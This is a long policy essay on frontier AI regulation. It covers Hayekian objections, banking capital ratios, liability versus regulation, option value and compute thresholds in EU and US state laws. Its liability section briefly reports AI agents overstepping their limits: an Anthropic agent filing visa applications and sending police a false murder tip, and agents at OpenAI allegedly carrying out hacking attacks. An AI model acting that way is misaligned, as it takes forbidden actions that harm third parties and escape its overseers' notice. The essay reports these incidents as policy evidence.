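Kirzner's process of discovery fails here too. Markets correct a mistake when it loses money for the person who made it, or when someone else can profit by fixing it. A mistake that leads to an attack on a hospital may meet neither condition. Kirzner wrote that he judged the market by how well it served its participants' goals, and the hospital is not a participant.

A follower of Hayek can reply that the market's failure does not give the government the missing knowledge. An official who wants developers to pay for the risks they create has to estimate those risks, and forecasters have almost no track record on such questions. The official also doesn't know the best way to make a model safe.

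The reply is convincing against a law that tells developers how to build their models, but less so against one that sets a limit and lets them choose how to meet it. When the United States began trading in sulphur dioxide permits, regulators did not need to know the cheapest way for power stations to cut pollution. Liability also leaves the choice of method to the developer.

### Knowledge inside the laboratories

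The central planner in Hayek's argument needed knowledge that was spread among millions of people. Before a new AI model is released, the staff of one company have most of the knowledge about it. Much of that knowledge, such as the amount of training compute and the results of tests, is also closer to the scientific kind that Hayek thought experts might have. A regulator could require the company to hand it over.

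*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the development process can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Lawmakers need much less foresight to write a disclosure duty than a safety standard, because they can require developers to report dangerous abilities without knowing which ones will appear.

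Hayek's followers have a reply here too. An engineer may have a hunch that a model is behaving oddly but be unable to put it in a report. Test scores have the same weakness as the count of idle lathes, since two models with the same score may differ in ways that matter. The laboratory also doesn't know everything people will do with its model. That knowledge is scattered among the users, much as Hayek described.

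Outside experts with enough access can overcome some of these difficulties. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, for instance, drew on evidence that the company redacted from the published version. Inspectors probably learn more this way than they would from a standard form, but they can't learn how people will use a model, so a regulator also needs reports of misuse after release.

### Known rules and official discretion

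In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek defended general rules, known in advance and the same for everyone, against officials' discretion to decide each case. This follows from his view of knowledge, because people who know the rules can make plans using facts that only they have. If an official decides each case, people also have to guess what the official will decide. Hayek accepted that general regulations on how firms produce things could meet this standard, although he thought many of them were unwise.

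Under a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, a developer can work out before training whether the law will cover a model, and no official has to form an opinion about the model. If the law instead covered any model that would give a novice "significant help" with building a weapon, someone would have to decide how much help is significant, which test would show it, and how hard the testers should try to get the model to cooperate. The developer might learn the answers only after paying for the training.

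In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises the same difficulty about proposals to make laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to develop new ones. He finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

Opponents of regulation have made similar complaints about discretion. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, criticised what they called an escalation of government intervention against Anthropic. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could endanger free expression. A precise threshold would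 address these concerns better than a vague trigger.

The law could, however, make a trigger precise by naming a test, a procedure and a score, so that officials had nothing to interpret. The developer would still not know its model's score until late in training, but it would know in advance what score mattered. But a narrow test may miss dangers that a broader description would cover, and developers could train their models to stay below the score. Whoever writes a trigger therefore has to trade accuracy against predictability. A compute threshold, for example, is highly predictable but only loosely related to danger.

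Hayek's complaint about measurable quantities is consistent with his preference for clear rules, because he was criticizing economists who mistook a measurable quantity for the cause of a problem. Lawmakers can use a number as a boundary without making that mistake. A speed limit, for example, is useful even though speed is only one cause of accidents.

A more serious difficulty is that a fixed rule can become outdated. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. A compute threshold that nobody updates will eventually cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. Updating it by a published formula would preserve most of its predictability, whereas leaving each update to an official would bring back the discretion that Hayek disliked.

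Hayek's insistence on general rules also raises a problem for very high thresholds. He distrusted rules that single out a group, and a threshold that only three known companies can reach does this in effect, even if its wording is general. A lower threshold would be more general, but it would also burden the newcomers on whom Kirzner's process depends.

### Simple rules for complex banks

*The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a paper on banking by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, provides another argument for simple thresholds. They note that a physicist would need Newton's law of gravity to calculate where a frisbee will land, while a dog catches it by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. They argue that regulators should also rely on simple rules when they don't know how likely different outcomes are.

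Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) draw their main evidence from two measures of a bank's capital, the part of its funding that can absorb losses. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio counts riskier assets more heavily, so a bank with a risky business needs more capital to reach the same ratio.

Suppose a bank has £60 billion in government bonds, £40 billion in business loans and £4 billion of capital. Its leverage ratio is 4%. If the bonds have a risk weight of zero and the loans 100%, its risk-weighted ratio is £4 billion divided by £40 billion, or 10%. If the bank then adopts a model that rates the loans half as risky, the risk-weighted ratio rises to 20%, though its capital hasn't changed. From 2004 the international banking rules known as Basel II encouraged large banks to use their own models to set these weights.

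Haldane and Madouros tested how well each ratio, measured before the 2008 financial crisis, predicted which banks would fail. They started with about a hundred of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets, and counted any of these that needed government intervention as a failure. They then tested a much larger group of US banks, most of them small and regional.

| | Large global banks | US banks, mostly small |
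|---|---|---|
| Banks | about 100 | about 8,500 |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | Predicted failure (1% significance level) | Not significant at the 10% level |
| Risk-weighted ratio | Not significant | Predicted failure (1% significance level) |

The large banks that failed had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, than those that survived. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. The simplest measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its assets, explained about ten times as much as the official risk-weighted ratio.

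Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risk weights did badly because of overfitting, which happens when a model treats chance patterns in past data as lasting ones. A large bank might need to estimate thousands of default probabilities and related numbers, often from only 20 or 30 years of data. The most elaborate formula for forecasting technology costs failed in a similar way.

They tested the explanation on the US banks by comparing a model that used five indicators of a bank's health with models that used only one. When they estimated the models from 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted other banks' failures worse than each single-indicator model did, and worse than assuming that all banks were equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank held.

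They also generated artificial share prices from a known formula and found that a forecaster would need more than 400 years of daily prices before the correct formula predicted better than a much simpler one. The correct formula has more numbers to estimate, and with less data the errors in those estimates outweigh its advantages.

### How far the banking evidence goes

The 37 failures all came from one crisis, so they are weaker evidence than 37 unrelated failures would be. The result may have reversed for the small banks because risk weights work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Another possible explanation is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. Because the ratio ignores risk, the minimum gave banks a reason to buy riskier assets, which may have stopped the ratio from being informative. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which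 holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it.

Other studies support the main finding with qualifications. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped to predict failure among smaller ones. Aikman et al. found in simulations that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and extreme events are relatively common. According to Grill, Lang and Smith's *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, a minimum leverage ratio leads banks near the limit to take slightly more risk, but their extra capital more than offsets this.

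Regulators ended up using both measures. Buckmann and colleagues compare this to packing for a ski trip, where a coat protects against frostbite and sunscreen against sunburn. Haldane and Madouros also wanted to give the ratios more equal status. But they wanted a shorter rulebook partly so that experienced supervisors could use more judgement. Their paper therefore supports simple rules but not Hayek's objection to discretion.

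The comparison applies to AI only if training compute predicts danger. Haldane and Madouros could check their ratios against actual bank failures, but no comparable list of AI disasters exists. Researchers can check whether compute predicts scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but that would not show whether those abilities lead to actual harm.

The relationship would also have to be stable. A leverage ratio of 4% means much the same from one year to the next, because it compares a bank's capital with its own assets. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an absolute amount, and developers can do more with that much compute every year. A threshold that rose or fell by a formula, or was set relative to the largest current models, would be more like the leverage ratio.

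Capability evaluations share only some of the weaknesses of risk weights, so the lessons from risk weights apply to them only in part. A risk weight estimates future losses, while an evaluation observes what a model can do now. Overfitting is therefore a smaller concern for a single clear test than for a verdict that combines dozens of results using weights nobody has checked. The closest similarity is that the regulated company can do the measuring. Banks that used their own models could lower their capital requirements, and a developer that runs its own tests has a similar incentive to find that its model is safe.

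The compute threshold would also have to be hard for developers to get around. Grill and colleagues found only a small increase in risk-taking among banks, but a bank that raises its leverage ratio also gets a larger cushion against losses. A developer that trains a model just below the threshold gains no such protection. The threshold only determines which models receive scrutiny, so it does nothing about dangerous models below it.

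Even if all this held, lawmakers would still have to choose the right number. The first international leverage rule set a minimum of 3%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a ratio of about 4% would have best separated the large banks that failed from those that survived. They also calculated that preventing the failures would have required more than 7%, but they could work out both figures only after the crisis.

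## Acting before harm or waiting for evidence

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought governments tend to learn about the harms of every new technology too late, as the bank regulators did. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a government can easily steer a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

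One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Officials could act on the dust because everyone could see it. Nobody could have predicted the larger effects confidently enough to justify restricting cars.

Poor forecasts therefore don't settle whether to wait, because they make an early rule more likely to aim at the wrong problem but also make a serious problem more likely to surprise the government. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. A lawmaker can correct a compute threshold by changing one number, although Thierer's figures on regulations that were never updated suggest that this often doesn't happen. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that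 make the model work, can't correct that decision, because anyone may already have copied them.

### Liability or regulation

Relying on lawsuits is one way to wait for evidence. David Sacks argued for this in September 2026. After Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his post: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." In June, he had warned that an agency like the one that approves medicines could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He also thinks the danger is smaller than the companies claim. "I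 think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wants the government to enforce existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Sacks told Bloomberg that he agreed with her, according to a summary of the interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He also accepted some transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. So he doesn't reject every rule set in advance, and he mainly opposes requiring approval before release.

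The two main forms of liability are negligence, where a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where it pays even if it was careful, as tiger owners do in many places when their animal hurts someone. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for applying strict liability to AI. This approach suits people who distrust forecasts, because neither lawmakers nor judges have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken. But Kahn warns that it could hold back open-source AI. A developer who gives a model away earns little from it and can't control how people use it, yet could owe damages for any harm that results.

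In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when liability should be enough without regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when a company knows its own risks better than officials do, because the company can weigh each precaution against the damages it might owe. AI developers know far more than regulators about how they train and test their models, but governments know more about some of the dangers. For example, a developer can't easily tell whether its model's advice on biological weapons would help anyone, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

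Companies' limited ability to pay is a much bigger problem. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a $2 billion safeguard would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society $10 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the safeguard would save the company only $1 billion on average, and it has no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

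Insurance could close part of this gap if companies could get enough of it. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. There may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurers have also been withdrawing from AI risks in general (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

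Defenders of liability have some answers to this. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a jointly owned company. Each would have money at stake in the others' safety, and the insurer could enforce standards and review incidents. Criminal penalties are another possibility, because a prison sentence deters an executive whether or not the company could pay damages. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. However, a shared fund would have a limit, and there might be nobody left to sue after the very worst outcomes.

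An insurer also has to set a price, which requires a forecast. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for severe AI risks. That would be useful, but insurers would be estimating the kind of rare harm that forecasters have little record of predicting. Liability shifts the forecasting from lawmakers to developers and insurers, who may do it better because their own money is at stake.

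Shavell's point about escaping a lawsuit applies strongly to AI agents. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in old logs. Neither incident did much damage, but a victim can't sue over something that even the developer hasn't noticed. Some victims will know whom to blame, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents. Even then the outcome is uncertain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for dividing the blame between the company that made an agent and the customer who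 deployed it.

The Trump administration has itself gone beyond liability. On October 9 its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, as Eastland reports. A duty to report incidents supports liability by making lawsuits more likely to succeed, but it is also an instruction given in advance.

The strongest argument for liability is that it costs less to run, since courts have nothing to do until someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to examine safe developers as well as dangerous ones. With only a few developers at the frontier, the cost of regulation should be small compared with the damage from a disaster.

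Shavell concluded that liability should control ordinary accidents, and that governments should directly restrict activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. By this reasoning, lawsuits are a good remedy for a chatbot's bad tax advice but not for an epidemic. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using them together is generally an advantage. A regulator who can't tell which companies are most dangerous might require the same minimum precautions of all of them. The threat of lawsuits would then give the riskier companies a reason to do more, as long as they could pay damages.

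The European Union is close to this arrangement. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. It also has the AI Act, with its compute threshold. Sacks's objection to an approval process that replaces liability is good, because an approved developer would have little reason to do more than the minimum. The objection doesn't apply to a law that leaves liability in place, which Amodei says he wants.

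### Precise rules and later judgments

A court that asks whether a developer took reasonable care is applying a standard, and it mostly decides what the standard requires after the event. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, while "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to gather the information first, while standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what they require and a court has to work it out in each case.

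Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 3 per use. The rule is cheaper overall after more than 45 uses. Cost therefore favours rules for common, similar acts such as driving, and standards for rare, varied ones. Only a few developers train frontier models, and each model differs from the last, so a standard looks better for them on cost alone. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is likely to cover many more models, so it is closer to the conditions that favour a rule.

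Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. Drivers can learn what "reasonable speed" means from many earlier cases. A large AI developer can afford excellent lawyers, but they can't look up how a court will judge a danger that no court has considered, and if that danger is a catastrophe, the first case will come only after it has happened.

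Kaplow stresses that the timing of a law is separate from its level of detail. A rule written in advance can have as many conditions as lawmakers want, though critics of compute thresholds sometimes write as if it had to be crude. A capability trigger that names a test and a score is also a rule in Kaplow's sense. A standard spares lawmakers some forecasting, but developers then have to forecast what a court will decide.

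### When waiting keeps options open

Economists have a more exact argument for waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can undo the development, but an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later. If people are going to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now is better than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. The owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known, and economists call this gain option value.

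Suppose a dam across a canyon is worth 20 if the government builds it now and 18 if it waits a year. By then it will know whether the unspoilt canyon is worth 30 or nothing, which are equally likely. Building now gains 20 but loses a canyon worth 15 on average, for a net gain of 5. If the government waits, it builds only if the canyon turns out to be worthless, so it gains 18 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 9. Waiting is therefore better, even though building now would also be worthwhile on average.

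Opponents of AI rules can argue that a law, like the dam, is hard to undo. It creates an agency and a compliance industry, and it benefits established companies by keeping newcomers out. All of them have reasons to defend the law after it has stopped being useful. If the rule is harder to undo than the harm, option value is a reason to wait.

The same reasoning supports an early rule if the harm is harder to undo than the rule. Nobody can reverse an epidemic or retrieve stolen model weights, so a developer closes off options by releasing a model or failing to protect it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) takes this view in its notice of the *Radical Optionality* essay, calling the case for keeping options open "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. Sacks could reply that a lost lead over China is also hard to recover. How far each side is right depends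 on the rule. Lawmakers can repeal a duty to publish test results fairly easily, but they can't recover the time lost to a year-long ban on large training runs.

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their mathematical model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case the damage is proportional to its productivity and some sectors will be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems.

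Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large enough, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Simplified arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose the old technology produces 1 in some sector and the new one produces Q, so the gain from switching is Q − 1. If the new technology is dangerous, it will do 3Q of damage. At a 40% chance of danger, the expected damage is 1.2Q, which is more than the gain however productive the technology becomes. Once the chance falls to 20%, the expected damage is 0.6Q, and switching is worthwhile if Q is above 2.5. In a safer sector, where the damage would be only Q, switching is worthwhile if Q is above about 1.7, even while the chance is 40%. The full model also accounts for the future, where faster growth increases what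 society could lose by committing too early.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage it causes. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but is generally not enough, because some sectors are much riskier than others.

The model supports caution in general more than any particular AI rule. To use it, a regulator would need to know how likely the damage is and how large it would be. The model also assumes that years without harm are a sign of safety, which makes sense for a single technology but much less for a series of AI systems, each able to do things the last could not. And if people discover dangers mainly by using a technology, adopting it more slowly also delays those discoveries.

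### A worked example

A small calculation can show when poor forecasts favour waiting. Suppose a government can introduce a rule now at a cost of C = 1. The rule will prevent a harm of H = 50, which will otherwise occur with probability p. Or the government can wait for a warning. If the danger is real, it detects the danger in time with probability d and introduces the rule then. If there is no danger, it still gets a false alarm with probability f = 0.1 and introduces the rule for nothing. The average cost of waiting is

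p[dC + (1 − d)H] + (1 − p)fC

Acting now costs 1 whatever happens, so waiting is better if it costs less than 1. The table shows the cost of waiting for three values of p, and for a government that considers all three equally likely. The last column shows how often the warning has to come in time if waiting is to be the better choice.

| Chance of harm (p) | Cost if d = 50% | Cost if d = 80% | Cost if d = 95% | Waiting is better if d exceeds |
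|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 | always better |
| 5% | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 20% | 5.18 | 2.24 | 0.77 | 93% |
| All three equally likely | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 81% |

When p is below about 1.8%, waiting is the better choice even if the warning never comes in time. Above that, the choice depends heavily on d, and therefore on how quickly and reliably capability tests work.

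The expected loss from waiting rises linearly with p, so only the average of p matters. A government that thinks 1%, 5% and 20% are equally likely should do exactly what it would do if it were certain that p was 8.7%, and its doubt gives it no extra reason to wait. If it used the middle estimate of 5% instead, it would wrongly accept a warning system that works 65% of the time when it needs one that works 81% of the time. People who say that experts disagree too much to justify a rule are often claiming, in effect, that the true risk is near the bottom of the experts' range. They may be right, but they need a separate argument for that.

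The result depends heavily on the size of the harm, which nobody can forecast well. If H is 500 instead of 50, waiting is better at p = 5% only if the warning comes in time at least 97% of the time. At p = 1%, waiting was always better when H was 50, but when H is 500 the warning has to come in time at least 82% of the time.

The example also assumes the rule works perfectly. If p = 5% and the rule prevents only half of the harm, whether it is adopted early or late, waiting is better once d exceeds 29%. Critics who think a compute threshold would miss most dangerous models therefore have a much better argument for waiting than critics who merely think the experts are uncertain.

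The example's other simplifications favour either acting early or waiting. A rule written in a hurry after a warning might cost more than one written calmly now, or it might cost less because lawmakers would know what the danger was. An early rule might hinder inventions that nobody has thought of yet, as Kirzner feared, in which case C is too low. It might also make warnings more reliable, for instance by requiring developers to run tests, and acting early would then raise d. The example allows only one rule and one moment to decide, while real governments can start with a mild rule and add to it. It also ignores developers in other countries, whom the rule might not reach.

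### How much evidence to require

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The report mentions capability triggers, which are safeguards that start when new evidence of a risk appears, as one way to ease the dilemma.

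The dilemma is also less severe when a rule costs little. In the worked example, if warnings come in time in 80% of cases, acting now is better once p exceeds 8.4%. If the rule costs a tenth as much, that threshold falls to 0.9%. A reporting duty should therefore require less evidence than a ban, which costs more.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the lack of evidence. Since nobody can justify a probability of extinction, they want governments to choose policies that would help across a wide range of probabilities, including very low ones, and to reject restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the risk is high. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most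 neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, so their case for resilience doesn't depend on AI being weak.

Resilience helps a lot in the worked example. If better-defended computers and hospitals halved the harm from 50 to 25, a government facing a 5% risk could wait for evidence even if its warning system worked only 29% of the time. Improving these defences also takes much less foresight than regulating models, because a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

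But a government that declines to state a probability still acts on one. If the harm would be 50 times the cost of a rule and the warning comes in time 65% of the time, a government that waits is acting as though the risk were below about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government needs a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone, and that a number nobody can defend isn't good enough. This is a reasonable view of the burden of proof, but it is less convincing when the risk falls on third parties who never agreed to it. Resilience also has limits, since some defences take years to build and few would help against the most extreme outcomes.

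Bommasani and colleagues want policy to follow evidence, but they define evidence broadly to include modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), as well as observed harms. They think scientists have studied AI for too short a time for governments to demand the kind of proof that medicine gets from randomised trials. They also recommend policies that produce evidence, such as transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

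Someone who distrusts experts will object that accepting modelling as evidence means relying on forecasts under another name. The objection is partly right, because a simulation of an AI-assisted epidemic rests on many assumptions that nobody has checked. It applies much less to adversarial testing, which shows what a model has done. A regulator could accept both as evidence but give them very different weight.

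Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about demands for too much evidence. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study familiar harms that are simple to measure. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect unprecedented harms, even if those are the worst.

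Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases because the harm turned out to be real. They have the same weakness as a list of failed predictions, since they leave out the suspected harms that turned out not to be real. In 1977, for example, the US Congress required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it did so through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The history of tobacco shows that an industry can exploit a high standard of evidence, but not how often a lower standard would have led to pointless rules. The argument about biased disclosure avoids this problem because it depends on who holds the evidence now.

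Casper and colleagues still want governments to use evidence, and they list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study AI risks. Several of these overlap with what Bommasani and colleagues recommend. The worked example gives some idea of what such measures could be worth. Suppose that warnings come in time 80% of the time, and that a government considers risks of 1%, 5% and 20% equally likely but can find out which is correct before deciding. It would wait if the risk was 1% or 5% and act if it was 20%, which would lower its average cost from 1 to 0.61. Finding out would therefore be worth up to 0.39, more than a third of the cost of the rule.

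No study will settle the risk that neatly, and disclosure rules have drawbacks, including the risk of publishing something that helps an attacker. But the developers hold much of the relevant evidence, and a government that waits without asking for it may know little more in two years than it does now. Experts would learn much more during Thierer's proposed pause on new AI rules if developers had to give them their test results and incident reports.

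## How compute thresholds work and what they assume

A government that wants evidence from developers must first decide which developers to ask. A compute threshold settles this with simple arithmetic, but whoever sets the threshold is also making several forecasts.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has split into tokens (words or parts of words). Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more, because the computer also has to work out how a change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. So

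training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's published estimate. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

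A cloud provider can check a developer's answer about compute use by counting chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would take ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Other outsiders have a much harder time estimating compute, because many developers don't publish the figures. When a figure is missing, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Its list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI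 laws by a Washington think tank, puts it above 10^26. Regulators therefore need records from the developer or the cloud provider.

Rule-makers also need to decide which operations count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total. That reason is now weaker. By early 2025, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning so fast that OpenAI and Anthropic said they couldn't keep up the pace, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The European and Illinois laws count the later stages too.

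### The numbers in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main duties | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Tell the government about training runs, security measures and safety test results | None |
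| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Over $500 million for the fullest duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Over $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish facts about each new model, report incidents within 72 hours; from 2028, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit | Over $500 million for the framework and audit |

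The European threshold had not changed by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed it as in force. Officials can raise or lower it, and researchers have proposed a method for updating it. The EU also has a much lower threshold, 10^23, above which developers must document their models and have a copyright policy.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the non-profit Center Forward (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the newest of the state laws on July 6, 2026. It requires yearly independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives small developers above the compute threshold only the lighter duties. Large developers will release their models in all three states,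 so the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

The American threshold has outlasted the order that set it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the Illinois threshold matches the one in President Biden's order of October 2023. The first model known to have passed 10^26 was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. No model known to be above the order's main threshold was released to the public while the order was in force, but the order may still have produced some information because developers also had to report training runs they were planning.

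Anyone who sets a compute threshold is predicting that models trained with more compute will be more dangerous, and that few enough will cross the threshold for officials to examine them. The threshold also has to remain a useful indicator of danger for as long as the law lasts. Illinois's audits will begin more than four years after Biden's executive order.

### Does compute track danger?

The scaling laws relate compute to how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually brings higher scores on tests of ability, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it. More people also rely on it, so its failures matter more. The relationship with compute weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

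Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are fairly good evidence that compute and ability are correlated. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small given that the models with known compute ranged over a factor of about 50. However, Epoch AI compared only models of similar efficiency, and it doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

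The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate cited in September 2025 by the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better training methods. A threshold set just below Grok 4's training compute would have covered it and missed models that were about as capable.

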